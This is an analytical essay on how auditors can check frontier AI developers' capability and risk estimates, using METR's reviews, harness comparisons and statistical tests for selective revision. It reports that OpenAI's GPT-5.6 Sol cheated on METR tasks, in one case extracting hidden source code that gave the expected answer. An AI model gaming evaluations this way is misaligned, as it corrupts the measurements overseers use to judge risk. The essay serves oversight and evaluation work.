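METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, with very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on the internal version of the report. METR had agreed to this review before Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access.

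Anthropic redacted nothing from that review, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusions in response to the company's comments. But reviewers who have only the finished report can test little beyond its reasoning. To find out how the company settled on the higher risk rating in this section, for example, they would need the drafts and internal comments.

For the section on automated research, Anthropic gave METR a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other internal data. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that the analysis lasted about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, during which METR also interviewed employees.

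METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for faster AI progress, whereas Anthropic had concluded in August that they had not.

METR published what evidence it could for this view in a companion assessment. It estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* puts the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times as fast and reports METR's best guess that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

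These figures do not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, which requires AI to make research at least twice as fast as it would have been without AI. Suppose progress went from 1 unit a year to 2, and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7, just short of the threshold. If progress had tripled, with the same 80% share, AI would have multiplied the pace by about 2.1. The earlier pace may also have included some AI help, which would raise both multipliers. This is only a rough calculation from the October estimates, and the threshold has other conditions, but it shows how much the answer depends on uncertain inputs. Cotra nonetheless thought the threshold looked to have been crossed already, in a comment that Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

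The choice of models also affects the estimate. Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding the most recent internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. An auditor who was given a list of released models and not told about the internal ones could therefore get too low a figure, even if they did everything else correctly.

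METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers mostly cannot examine the internal evidence that METR could. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

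METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff disagreed to some extent. That makes the redactions a bigger problem, because a second group of experts might have read the same data differently. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much".

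None of this shows that Anthropic revised its August estimate selectively. Two organisations may have read ambiguous evidence differently. But the disagreement suggests that an auditor should first ask for records such as Anthropic's earlier internal estimates of the speed-up, with their dates, and any argument by staff before August that the company had crossed the threshold.

### Assurance levels and internal audit

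METR's reviews differed so much in depth that the label "external review" is little help in judging how far to rely on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show such differences. They range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. By METR's own account of it, the pilot review was far below the top level.

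When an auditor traces revisions, the level should depend mainly on how the auditor obtained the records. An auditor who reads documents chosen by the company can catch careless mistakes and one-sided checks that nobody thought to hide. To catch deliberate concealment, the auditor would need to pull logs directly from the company's systems and choose whom to interview. If the audit report stated the level, readers could better judge how much weight to give a sentence such as "we found no selective revision".

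Even well-equipped external auditors usually arrive after staff have made their first estimates, but someone inside the company can save those estimates at the time. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, argues that developers should have a team that checks their risk management and reports directly to the board, independently of senior management. The team could find ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers.

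Stelling and colleagues found little of this kind in most developers' published frameworks. Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team does some of this work, but it reports its criticism to the people who make the decision. An internal auditor could instead tell the board how many adverse and how many favourable results the company had rechecked, and keep copies of the first versions for an outside auditor. Sealing those copies would make later changes easier to detect.

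Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior management can capture it, and that it depends on people skilled enough to recognise bad practice. An internal auditor is also paid by the company and may own shares in it, which would make it hard to press a colleague about a change that allowed a major release to go ahead. Saving every first estimate automatically would depend less on the auditor's courage, and an outside auditor could then ask about any gap in the files.

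## Comparing a developer's estimates with independent measurements

Most outsiders will never see a developer's drafts or logs, but they can compare its published estimates with independent measurements, which someone else designed, ran and scored. If a developer habitually understates how dangerous its models are, independent results should tend to be higher than its own. They can also be higher for innocent reasons, so a gap is informative only if the comparison is fair.

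### What makes a comparison fair

The developer and the independent tester need to test the same version of the model. Meta's "experimental" Llama 4 Maverick behaved differently from the version Meta released, so a score for one was a poor guide to the other. For tests of weapons-related capabilities, it also matters whether the version was trained to refuse dangerous requests.

The developer's estimate and the independent measurement also need to cover the same capability. In judging Claude Opus 4.6, METR relied on its own evaluations and the model's public record, while Anthropic had relied mainly on a staff survey. Both kinds of evidence supported the same conclusion, which is useful, but neither was a check on the accuracy of the other.

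The scaffold and the budget should be comparable too. Suppose a model solves a task on 20% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while one who allows ten and counts any success will record a success 89% of the time. Both can report honestly and still appear to disagree about the model.

Developers and independent evaluators both need to state their uncertainty. If a developer publishes a score of 40% without saying how many tasks or runs it is based on, readers can't tell whether an outside score of 50% contradicts it.

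### Telling a real gap from noise

The standard test divides the gap between two estimates by the standard error of that gap. If the estimates are *x*₁ and *x*₂, with standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂, and the errors are independent, then:

*z* = (*x*₁ − *x*₂) / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

If the two true values are equal, *z* will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time.

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 40% of 200 tasks, and an outside tester finds that it solved 52% of another 200 tasks of the same kind. Each result has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the 12-point gap is 2.4 times its standard error of 4.9 points. If the model's true success rate were the same in both tests, a gap at least this large would occur about 1.5% of the time, so chance does not easily explain it. The 95% confidence intervals, 33% to 47% and 45% to 59%, still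 overlap slightly, which people often mistake for a sign that two results agree.

If both sides use the same 200 tasks, they can detect smaller gaps by looking only at the tasks where their results differ. Suppose the developer's run solved 80 tasks and the outsider's solved 96. Treated as separate samples, these results are only 1.6 standard errors apart. But if 22 tasks were solved only by the outsider's run and six only by the developer's, the evidence of a gap is stronger. If the two set-ups were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 0.4% of the time. Developers therefore make their estimates much easier to check when they publish results task by task.

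An outsider who compares a developer's estimates with independent measurements for twenty capabilities should expect about one gap larger than 1.96 standard errors by chance, and reporting only that gap would be selective too.

A small gap that persists over many releases is usually more informative than one large gap. Suppose a developer's estimates are on average four points below independent ones, and each comparison has a standard error of five points. No single release would look suspicious, but over twelve releases the standard error of the average gap falls to 5/√12, or 1.4 points, and the four-point gap is 2.8 times that. A single large gap may come from a broken tool or a wrong setting in one release, whereas a habit of rechecking adverse results would carry over from one release to the next.

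A constant difference in method would also produce a gap that persists across releases. For example, a developer that always uses a weaker scaffold than the outsider does will always get lower estimates. An auditor can distinguish this from selective revision by comparing the gaps on safety tests with those on the benchmarks the developer uses in its marketing. A weak scaffold should lower both kinds of score, while selective revision should lower the developer's scores where a high score would trigger safeguards and raise them where a high score attracts customers. The twelve comparisons also need to be reasonably independent. If both sides reuse the same faulty test for every release, the results amount to one piece of evidence.

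### One model with two harnesses

A large gap between scores can come entirely from the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules and goal itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for OpenAI's model with two harnesses (scaffolds). The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets too long.

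| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (nearest $1,000) | Cost, Provider Adapter (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

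ARC Prize published both the 99.9% and the 62.7%. If OpenAI had published the higher score and ARC Prize only the lower one, readers might well have suspected OpenAI of inflating its score. The Provider Adapter runs cost less at every level of effort, so a bigger budget does not explain the gap.

ARC Prize now reports both results because the Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. A widely repeated comparison set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol with the Standard harness. The Next Web had published the comparison without mentioning this difference, as it acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the Standard harness, the two models scored 62.7%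 and 7.8%, so about 37 points of the 92-point gap came from the change of harness.

OpenAI had been looking into the harness since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The company wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the score had puzzled it because the model did well at other games and at advanced mathematics. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

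As OpenAI described it, this check was one-sided. The company looked for the cause of a low score that was commercially unfavorable, and said it had previously traced another surprisingly low public score to a generic harness that dropped reasoning. It described no similar search for settings that made a score too high. OpenAI's explanation for the low score is still well supported, because ARC Prize later saw a large gain from the same kinds of features with a different model.

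If the test had measured weapons knowledge, a low score would have been favourable to OpenAI, and the company would have had less reason to be puzzled by it. The same two settings could then have stayed off, making the model look less dangerous than it was.

### When outside testers find too little

An outside tester can also underestimate a model, and then agreement with the developer is misleading. Suppose a model can score 60% on a dangerous task with the best available scaffold, and the threshold is 50%. The developer first measures 55%, then revises this to 45% after checking only for errors that made the score too high. An outside tester with a generic scaffold and little time gets 44%. The two results are almost identical, and both wrongly place the model below the threshold.

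An independent score above the developer's deserves more weight than one that matches or falls below it. Once the outside evaluator has ruled out cheating and leaked answers, a higher score shows that the model can do more than the developer estimated. A matching or lower score may show only that the evaluator did not elicit the model's full capability.

Developers can reduce this problem by giving outsiders their best scaffold and enough time to learn it. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold (METR, 2026). Even with a good set-up, results can depend on how evaluators score them. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that METR's estimate of how long a task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating.

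### METR's evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic often reports in its system cards that external tests support its own findings. In the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026, Anthropic judged that the model was far from able to substitute for its research scientists and engineers. It also reported that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It added that external testing had "produced findings consistent with this determination".

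METR (2026) reports that, for that testing, it had access to the model for ten business days through an API, a connection that lets outside software send requests to the model. Its five tasks included a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR wanted to find out whether using Claude Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model.

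These questions are close to Anthropic's, but METR stated that it did not set out to verify claims about any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. If "dramatically" means much more than double, research could have sped up by a factor of 2.2 without METR calling the change dramatic. METR's finding would then be consistent with Anthropic's even though Anthropic's was wrong.

Tests of the model itself also bear more directly on METR's first question than on its second. Even a complete list of the tasks the model can do would not show how much Anthropic's staff used its predecessors over the summer, or whether the staff got more done. An outsider needs company records to answer that.

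Anthropic had cited METR similarly for its previous releases. In June, it described METR's testing as consistent with its view that Claude Mythos 5 remained well below Anthropic's human engineers and that the model's capabilities were on the expected trend. In September, it described METR's testing as consistent with the view that Claude Mythos 5.1 would accelerate research in line with current trends. But in November, after seeing much more internal data, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold by mid-July.

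METR did not necessarily contradict itself, since it had asked a somewhat different question and had better evidence by November. But a reader who counted three consistent external tests as three confirmations of Anthropic's position on that threshold would have been overconfident. They would also have relied partly on Anthropic's summary of METR's work, and Anthropic had been able to edit METR's own summary of the Opus 5.5 evaluation before METR approved the final text. Readers cannot tell from the word "consistent" alone whether the test would have come out differently if the company had been wrong.

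### How much AI speeds people up

METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools compared people's beliefs with measurements more directly. METR recruited 16 experienced open-source programmers, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, and the measured result is about four standard errors from the programmers' estimate after the trial.

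That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. This time the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

The returning group's change from 19% more time to 18% less is 37 percentage points, or about 2.4 standard errors. This calculation is rough because the same people took part in both trials and the second interval is lopsided. METR considers the new data an unreliable guide to how much AI now helps. The main difficulty is selection. More programmers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did held back some tasks for the same reason.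 One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. METR thinks selection probably makes its estimate a lower bound on the true speed-up. METR (2026) concluded in a progress report for the same month that recent models materially speed up programmers.

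*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, gives some idea of what the missing tasks might have shown. It estimated a speed-up of 6% over the whole sample but 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The programmer who gained most was 25% faster. So people's expectations were somewhat informative about which tasks would benefit, even though the 2025 participants had been wrong about the average effect.

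Comparing these results with the median doubling of productivity that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Opus 4.6 requires caution. METR's returning programmers took 18% less time, which means they could do about 22% more in the same hours. For the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, heavy users at Anthropic had reported a median twofold gain and a mean above threefold, according to a comment by the AI researcher Hjalmar Wijk that the LessWrong user wunan reposted. Wijk suspected that these figures were too high.

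But this comparison fails most of the conditions for a fair one, because the models, the people and the work all differed. METR measured time per task, while Anthropic's staff judged their overall productivity, which could include work they would never have attempted without AI. METR's figure is also probably too low. The 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust self-reports, but it does not show how much to correct a different group's reports about a newer model.

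Staff who overestimate how much a model speeds up their work make it look closer to a threshold for automated research, an error that goes against the developer's interest. So if Anthropic's survey figures are inflated, they are poor evidence of selective revision.

### Estimates that outsiders cannot yet check

Some of the most important estimates have no independent counterpart. One is the index Anthropic publishes of how much of its AI research Claude leads. Anthropic uses its own models to rate the work, and a model might rate another model's work too generously or overlook times when a person rescued a project. The index could also change if Anthropic switched to a newer rating model, even if the way the company works had not changed. To check for these problems, Anthropic could have independent experts rate a random sample of the same work, including some from earlier months, without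 seeing the model's ratings.

Outsiders can look for public signs of automated research, but these are hard to interpret. METR (2026) points to published cases in which AI systems have contributed to research. However, people mostly report the successes, and it is difficult to tell how much the AI contributed. Outsiders can also measure whether new models are improving faster than before. To attribute an acceleration to AI, they must separate its contribution from those of human researchers and extra computing power, and they can see the acceleration only after it has produced a better model.

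Outside testers may also lack access to the best models, because companies can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models and reports that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure. Even a perfect measurement of a public model could greatly understate what a company can already do with an internal one.

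For the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The companies also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. METR assessed each company over a fixed period instead of assessing one model at its release, so a company could not avoid the assessment by delaying a launch. According to METR's *Progress Report March – June 2026*, the evidence included six benchmarks, four of them METR's own, and eight open-ended challenge tasks.

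METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose in the public report, but they had no right to approve the report itself. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

This arrangement lets an outsider compare a company's private estimates with independent tests of the same internal models. Readers of the public report are much less able to make this comparison, because companies could redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers would struggle to tell whose estimates were furthest from METR's findings.

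Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could also leave the pilot without any public notice. If companies are more likely to leave after seeing an unfavourable private report, those that remain will look safer on average than those that started. METR disclosed the rule and did not report that any company had used it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, covering August to October 2026. If METR published how many companies began and finished each exercise, readers could at least tell whether any had dropped out.

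## Testing whether an estimate is stable

An auditor without an independent measurement can still test whether a developer's estimate is stable, meaning that it stays on the same side of the threshold when someone repeats the measurement or makes a different but equally reasonable choice in the analysis. An unstable estimate gives little support for a rule-out even if nobody revised it selectively, and staff can easily revise it until it suits them.

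A stable estimate can still be wrong. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that developers should publish and defend the assumptions behind their tests, for example that the test tasks are a good proxy for the dangerous task and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. If one of these assumptions is false, every repeat of the test will have the same error.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor learns |
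|---|---|---|
| Repeat the measurement | The first answers or scores, and a way to ask or test again | How often results change by themselves, and in which direction |
| Recompute the estimate | The raw data and a list of defensible analysis choices | The share of analyses that cross the threshold |
| Test the revisions | Many dated probabilities for the same questions | Whether the revisions were predictable or too large |
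| Look for clustering | Dozens of estimates close to a threshold | Whether too many fall just on the favourable side |
| Fix the first estimate in advance | A plan or estimate recorded before the results | What changed afterwards |

### Repeating the measurement

To test a staff survey, an auditor can ask every respondent the same question again a few weeks later. Respondents should not see their first answers, and whoever contacts them should not know those answers. The auditor then counts how many people switched from yes to no and how many from no to yes.

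In the earlier example, 30% of staff believe that a model has reached a threshold and 15% of answers are mistakes, so 36% say yes. If staff answer a second time and their mistakes are independent of their first ones, about 36% will say yes again, but they won't all be the same people. About 12.75% of staff will switch from yes to no, and another 12.75% from no to yes. The total share who switch is 2*e*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the error rate, so a total of 25.5% implies an error rate of 15%. Without anyone asking a colleague to reconsider, the auditor can then calculate the true share of believers as (0.36 − 0.15) / (1 − 2 × 0.15) = 0.30.

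As many respondents switch from yes to no as from no to yes, but fewer said yes to begin with, so a larger fraction of them will change their answer (35%, against 20% of those who said no). A developer that asked only the yes respondents again would lose about a third of its adverse answers through respondents' carelessness alone.

METR (2026) found a similar effect in the data behind its time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The longest tasks in its collection are probably slightly shorter than measured, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its measured time was too high. More human attempts per task would help, but in the version of the collection released in January,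 METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

A survey of sixteen people is too small for this method. If the error rate were 15%, about four of them would switch, and all four would switch in the same direction by chance one time in eight. People may also remember their first answers, or learn more about the model while they wait. Someone who misread the question once may also misread it the same way again, which would look like stability. The auditor can check for that by giving a random half of the respondents a reworded question.

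For scored tests, the random rechecks described earlier often take fewer resources. They should cover both successes and failures, and the reviewers should not know how the developer scored each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a process that partly does this. METR runs a model six times on each task, flags runs in which the model may have cheated, and has several people review the flagged runs, which can only lower the score. METR also checks whether the model used up its token budget, and this check can raise the score. Reading a random sample of the unflagged runs too would show how much cheating the flags miss.

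### Recomputing under every defensible choice

In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the choices they could reasonably have made, run the analysis with every combination, and see how much the result depends on those choices. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) describes it as a way to review how robust a finding is. For a capability estimate, the most useful output is the share of combinations in which the model exceeds the threshold.

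METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an estimate can depend on one choice. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
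|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

If a policy had required stronger safeguards at 50 hours, the treatment of cheating alone would have determined whether they were required. Counting cheating as failure understates the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly but found a shortcut first, while counting it as success gives credit for work the model may be unable to do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR said that none of the three figures was a robust measurement. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far beyond others and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.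 A developer in the same position could close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks, as Anthropic did for some of its BrowseComp problems.

Less visible choices matter too. METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task that takes a human *t* hours is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software finds the values of *h* and β that best fit the results. Until March 2026, it also penalised large values of β by mistake, which made the curves too shallow and overstated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR corrected this on 3 March, and the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

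METR then looked for other choices that could have affected its results and published what it found. The table shows Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon, in hours, under sixteen combinations of choices. METR published the noise-adjusted figures and the size of each adjustment, and most of the unadjusted figures here are calculated from those.

| Shape of the success curve | All tasks | Private tasks only | All tasks, adjusted for noise in task lengths | Private tasks only, adjusted |
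|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12.0 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Standard, with a small chance of failing even trivial tasks | 11.2 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Standard, with the same steepness for every model | 8.4 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis | 11.2 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The model would cross an eight-hour threshold in four of the sixteen combinations and a six-hour threshold in eleven. METR's published figure of about 12 hours is the highest in the table. METR has no model to sell, so it had little reason to prefer a high figure, but a developer that wanted to rule out the capability could have picked almost any other cell and defended the choice.

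Some choices are better than others, so four of the sixteen estimates being over the threshold does not mean there is a 25% chance that the model is. The curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on tasks METR had held back. Using only private tasks would guard against a model having seen the answers in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. The drop from 12.0 to 7.2 hours came almost entirely from a handful of research engineering tasks at which the model was unusually good. The adjustment for noise depends on extrapolation, and METR warned readers not to rely on it too heavily.

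The choice of tasks matters even more than the choice of analysis. METR's confidence intervals reflect the uncertainty from task choice, and often extend a factor of two in both directions. In a January post for METR (2026), one of the method's main creators wrote that many people overstate its precision. The critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Claude Opus 4.6's 98% success rate on the 82 shortest tasks is almost no evidence of whether it can do day-long ones. In reply, a METR employee agreed that the model's time horizon was beyond what the tasks could accurately measure. Recomputing the score in more ways will not fix a test that lacks hard enough tasks.

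An auditor can also vary the grader. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, replaced the language model that graded many of the answers with another, and all nine of its main results held. It could not do this for five safety benchmarks, including HarmBench, because each has its own purpose-built grader and the study had no second set of verdicts.

AI systems can now produce many analyses with little effort. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI analysts the same data and hypothesis, and had a separate AI auditor screen each analysis for valid methods. The analysts still reached different conclusions, and their choices varied systematically with the language model and its assigned persona. A developer could therefore generate a hundred analyses and publish the one it preferred. *Agentic Path Maps* warns of this risk,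 and also warns that a large number of poorly justified options can hide a real effect.

The list of options should be fixed before anyone sees the results, preferably not by the developer alone. It should also define what counts as a failed analysis, because failures can be more common than published studies suggest. In *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a multiverse analysis of social science research with choices fixed in advance, one language model failed completely in 36 cases because of unsuitable settings.

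### Testing the direction and size of revisions

A forecaster who expects to lower an estimate next week should lower it now. An unbiased forecaster's revisions should therefore be unpredictable, so past revisions should not help anyone guess the next one. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested this on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones, probably because forecasters absorb news too slowly. A developer's revisions may be predictable for the same reason, rather than because the developer revises selectively.

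The test needs repeated forecasts of one fixed event, as Nordhaus (1985) emphasised in an earlier version of the paper. An auditor could use a team's weekly estimates of the probability that a particular model will turn out to have crossed a threshold. Estimates for a series of models would not work, because the models themselves differ.

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) test the size of revisions. They show that when people update their beliefs rationally, the expected movement in their beliefs equals the expected reduction in their uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 0.5 and zero when someone is sure.

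Suppose a team's probability that a model has crossed a threshold goes from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.4, then to 0.1. The movement is 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.34. Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a reduction of 0.16. The team's beliefs moved about twice as much as expected from the reduction in uncertainty.

A single path like this is weak evidence, because the two quantities are equal only on average and new information sometimes points the wrong way at first. In a draft of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show that if a path starts at 0.5 and ends in certainty, a rational person's movement will exceed 2.69 at most 5% of the time. A movement of 0.34 is far below that. Their main test combines many paths, and they recommend it only when the total movement is at least 3, which would take about nine paths like this one. Ordinary forecasters also fail the test. Across nearly 300 geopolitical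 questions, the beliefs of more than three thousand people moved 20% more than they should have.

This test is also poorly suited to finding selective revision. For a change from *p* to *q*, the excess movement is (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*), so the test detects a tendency to drift back towards 0.5. Suppose a team always starts at 0.5 and always revises down to 0.1. The movement and the reduction in uncertainty are both 0.16 each time, so the excess movement is zero and the team passes, even though every revision was predictable.

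A simpler calculation would catch that team. An unbiased team's upward and downward revisions should cancel out over many questions, so the auditor can test whether the average revision is zero. However, the auditor may have trouble finding enough revisions. If revisions have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the bias shifts their average by 0.05 in the favourable direction, the auditor needs about 125 independent revisions for an 80% chance of detecting it.

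All of these belief tests need probabilities, but developers mostly publish ratings such as "very low". Estimates in units such as hours don't solve the problem, because Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of revised expectations can be rational if the quantity was uncertain enough to begin with. Developers could make the tests possible by having staff record dated probabilities, even if the records stayed private until an audit.

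In the Claude Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic followed up with five staff and afterwards counted all five as favourable. A sign test would be invalid here because it assumes that each answer could have changed in either direction, and Anthropic had reopened only adverse answers. The test would treat the changes like five coin tosses, with a 1 in 32 chance of all five being favourable. But even an honest follow-up would produce five favourable changes if all five people had made mistakes. The sign test would become valid if Anthropic asked all sixteen people again and counted the switches in both directions.

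### Looking for clusters just below a threshold

If developers nudge their estimates until they pass, unusually many should fall just on the favourable side of the threshold and unusually few just on the other side. The economist Justin McCrary published a formal test for this pattern in 2008. The auditor collects many estimates, measures how far each one is from its threshold, and estimates their density just on either side of the threshold. Without manipulation, the two densities should be about equal. A sudden drop from the favourable side to the other suggests that somebody is moving estimates across the threshold.

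A rough calculation shows how much data this takes. Suppose estimates close to the threshold would fall evenly on both sides without manipulation, but developers push a third of the adverse ones across. The split becomes two to one. The auditor needs about 70 estimates close to the threshold to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split. If only a tenth of all estimates are that close, the auditor needs about 700 in total.

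There are not nearly enough AI releases to test whether an estimate is stable. Between March 2025 and May 2026, METR added a little over twenty models to its time horizon page. They came from many developers with different policies, and METR says the page is not a complete record of the most capable models.

An auditor inside a company might do better by pooling all the tests that have a pass mark, across several models and snapshots. A developer may run dozens of these tests for each release. But results from the same model tend to rise and fall together, so 70 of them provide less information than 70 independent results. The auditor should also measure each result against the pass mark in force before testing began, because a developer could otherwise hide a cluster of results near the mark by moving it.

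A real cluster may still have a legitimate cause. A company might deliberately stop training a model just short of a threshold, which is what the threshold is supposed to encourage. The method also misses large revisions, because an estimate that moves from well above the threshold to well below it leaves no cluster just below it.

### Fixing the first estimate in advance

An auditor can avoid much of this statistical work if the developer commits to a first version before having a reason to change it. In preregistration, researchers publish or deposit their plan before collecting data. The main argument for this, given in *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), is that adjusting thresholds after seeing the outcomes introduces selection bias. For a staff survey, the plan would say who will receive it, how many adverse answers would prevent a rule-out, and whom the company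 will contact afterwards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, covers whether evaluators made a timestamped plan that anyone can verify, including the criteria for leaving tasks out.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) shows how to do this strictly. Before testing Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the researchers put their predictions, pass marks, exact prompts and grading scripts in a single file for each set of tests. They then computed the file's SHA-256 hash, a 64-character string that changes if someone alters even one comma. Whenever anyone updates the project, software recomputes the hash and checks that it still matches. The researchers were particularly worried about criteria written in ordinary language, because these are easy to reword.

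Hashes also suit companies that want to keep their estimates secret, since nobody can reconstruct a document from its hash. A developer could send an auditor the hash of its first risk estimate and reveal the estimate months later. A hash proves what a file contained but not when it existed, so somebody outside the company needs to receive the hash on the day the estimate is made. If the estimate is only a word or two, the developer should add a string of random characters before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could hash "low" and "very low" and see which one matches. The auditor also needs a list of all the hashes, because a developer could otherwise hash two different estimates and later reveal only one.

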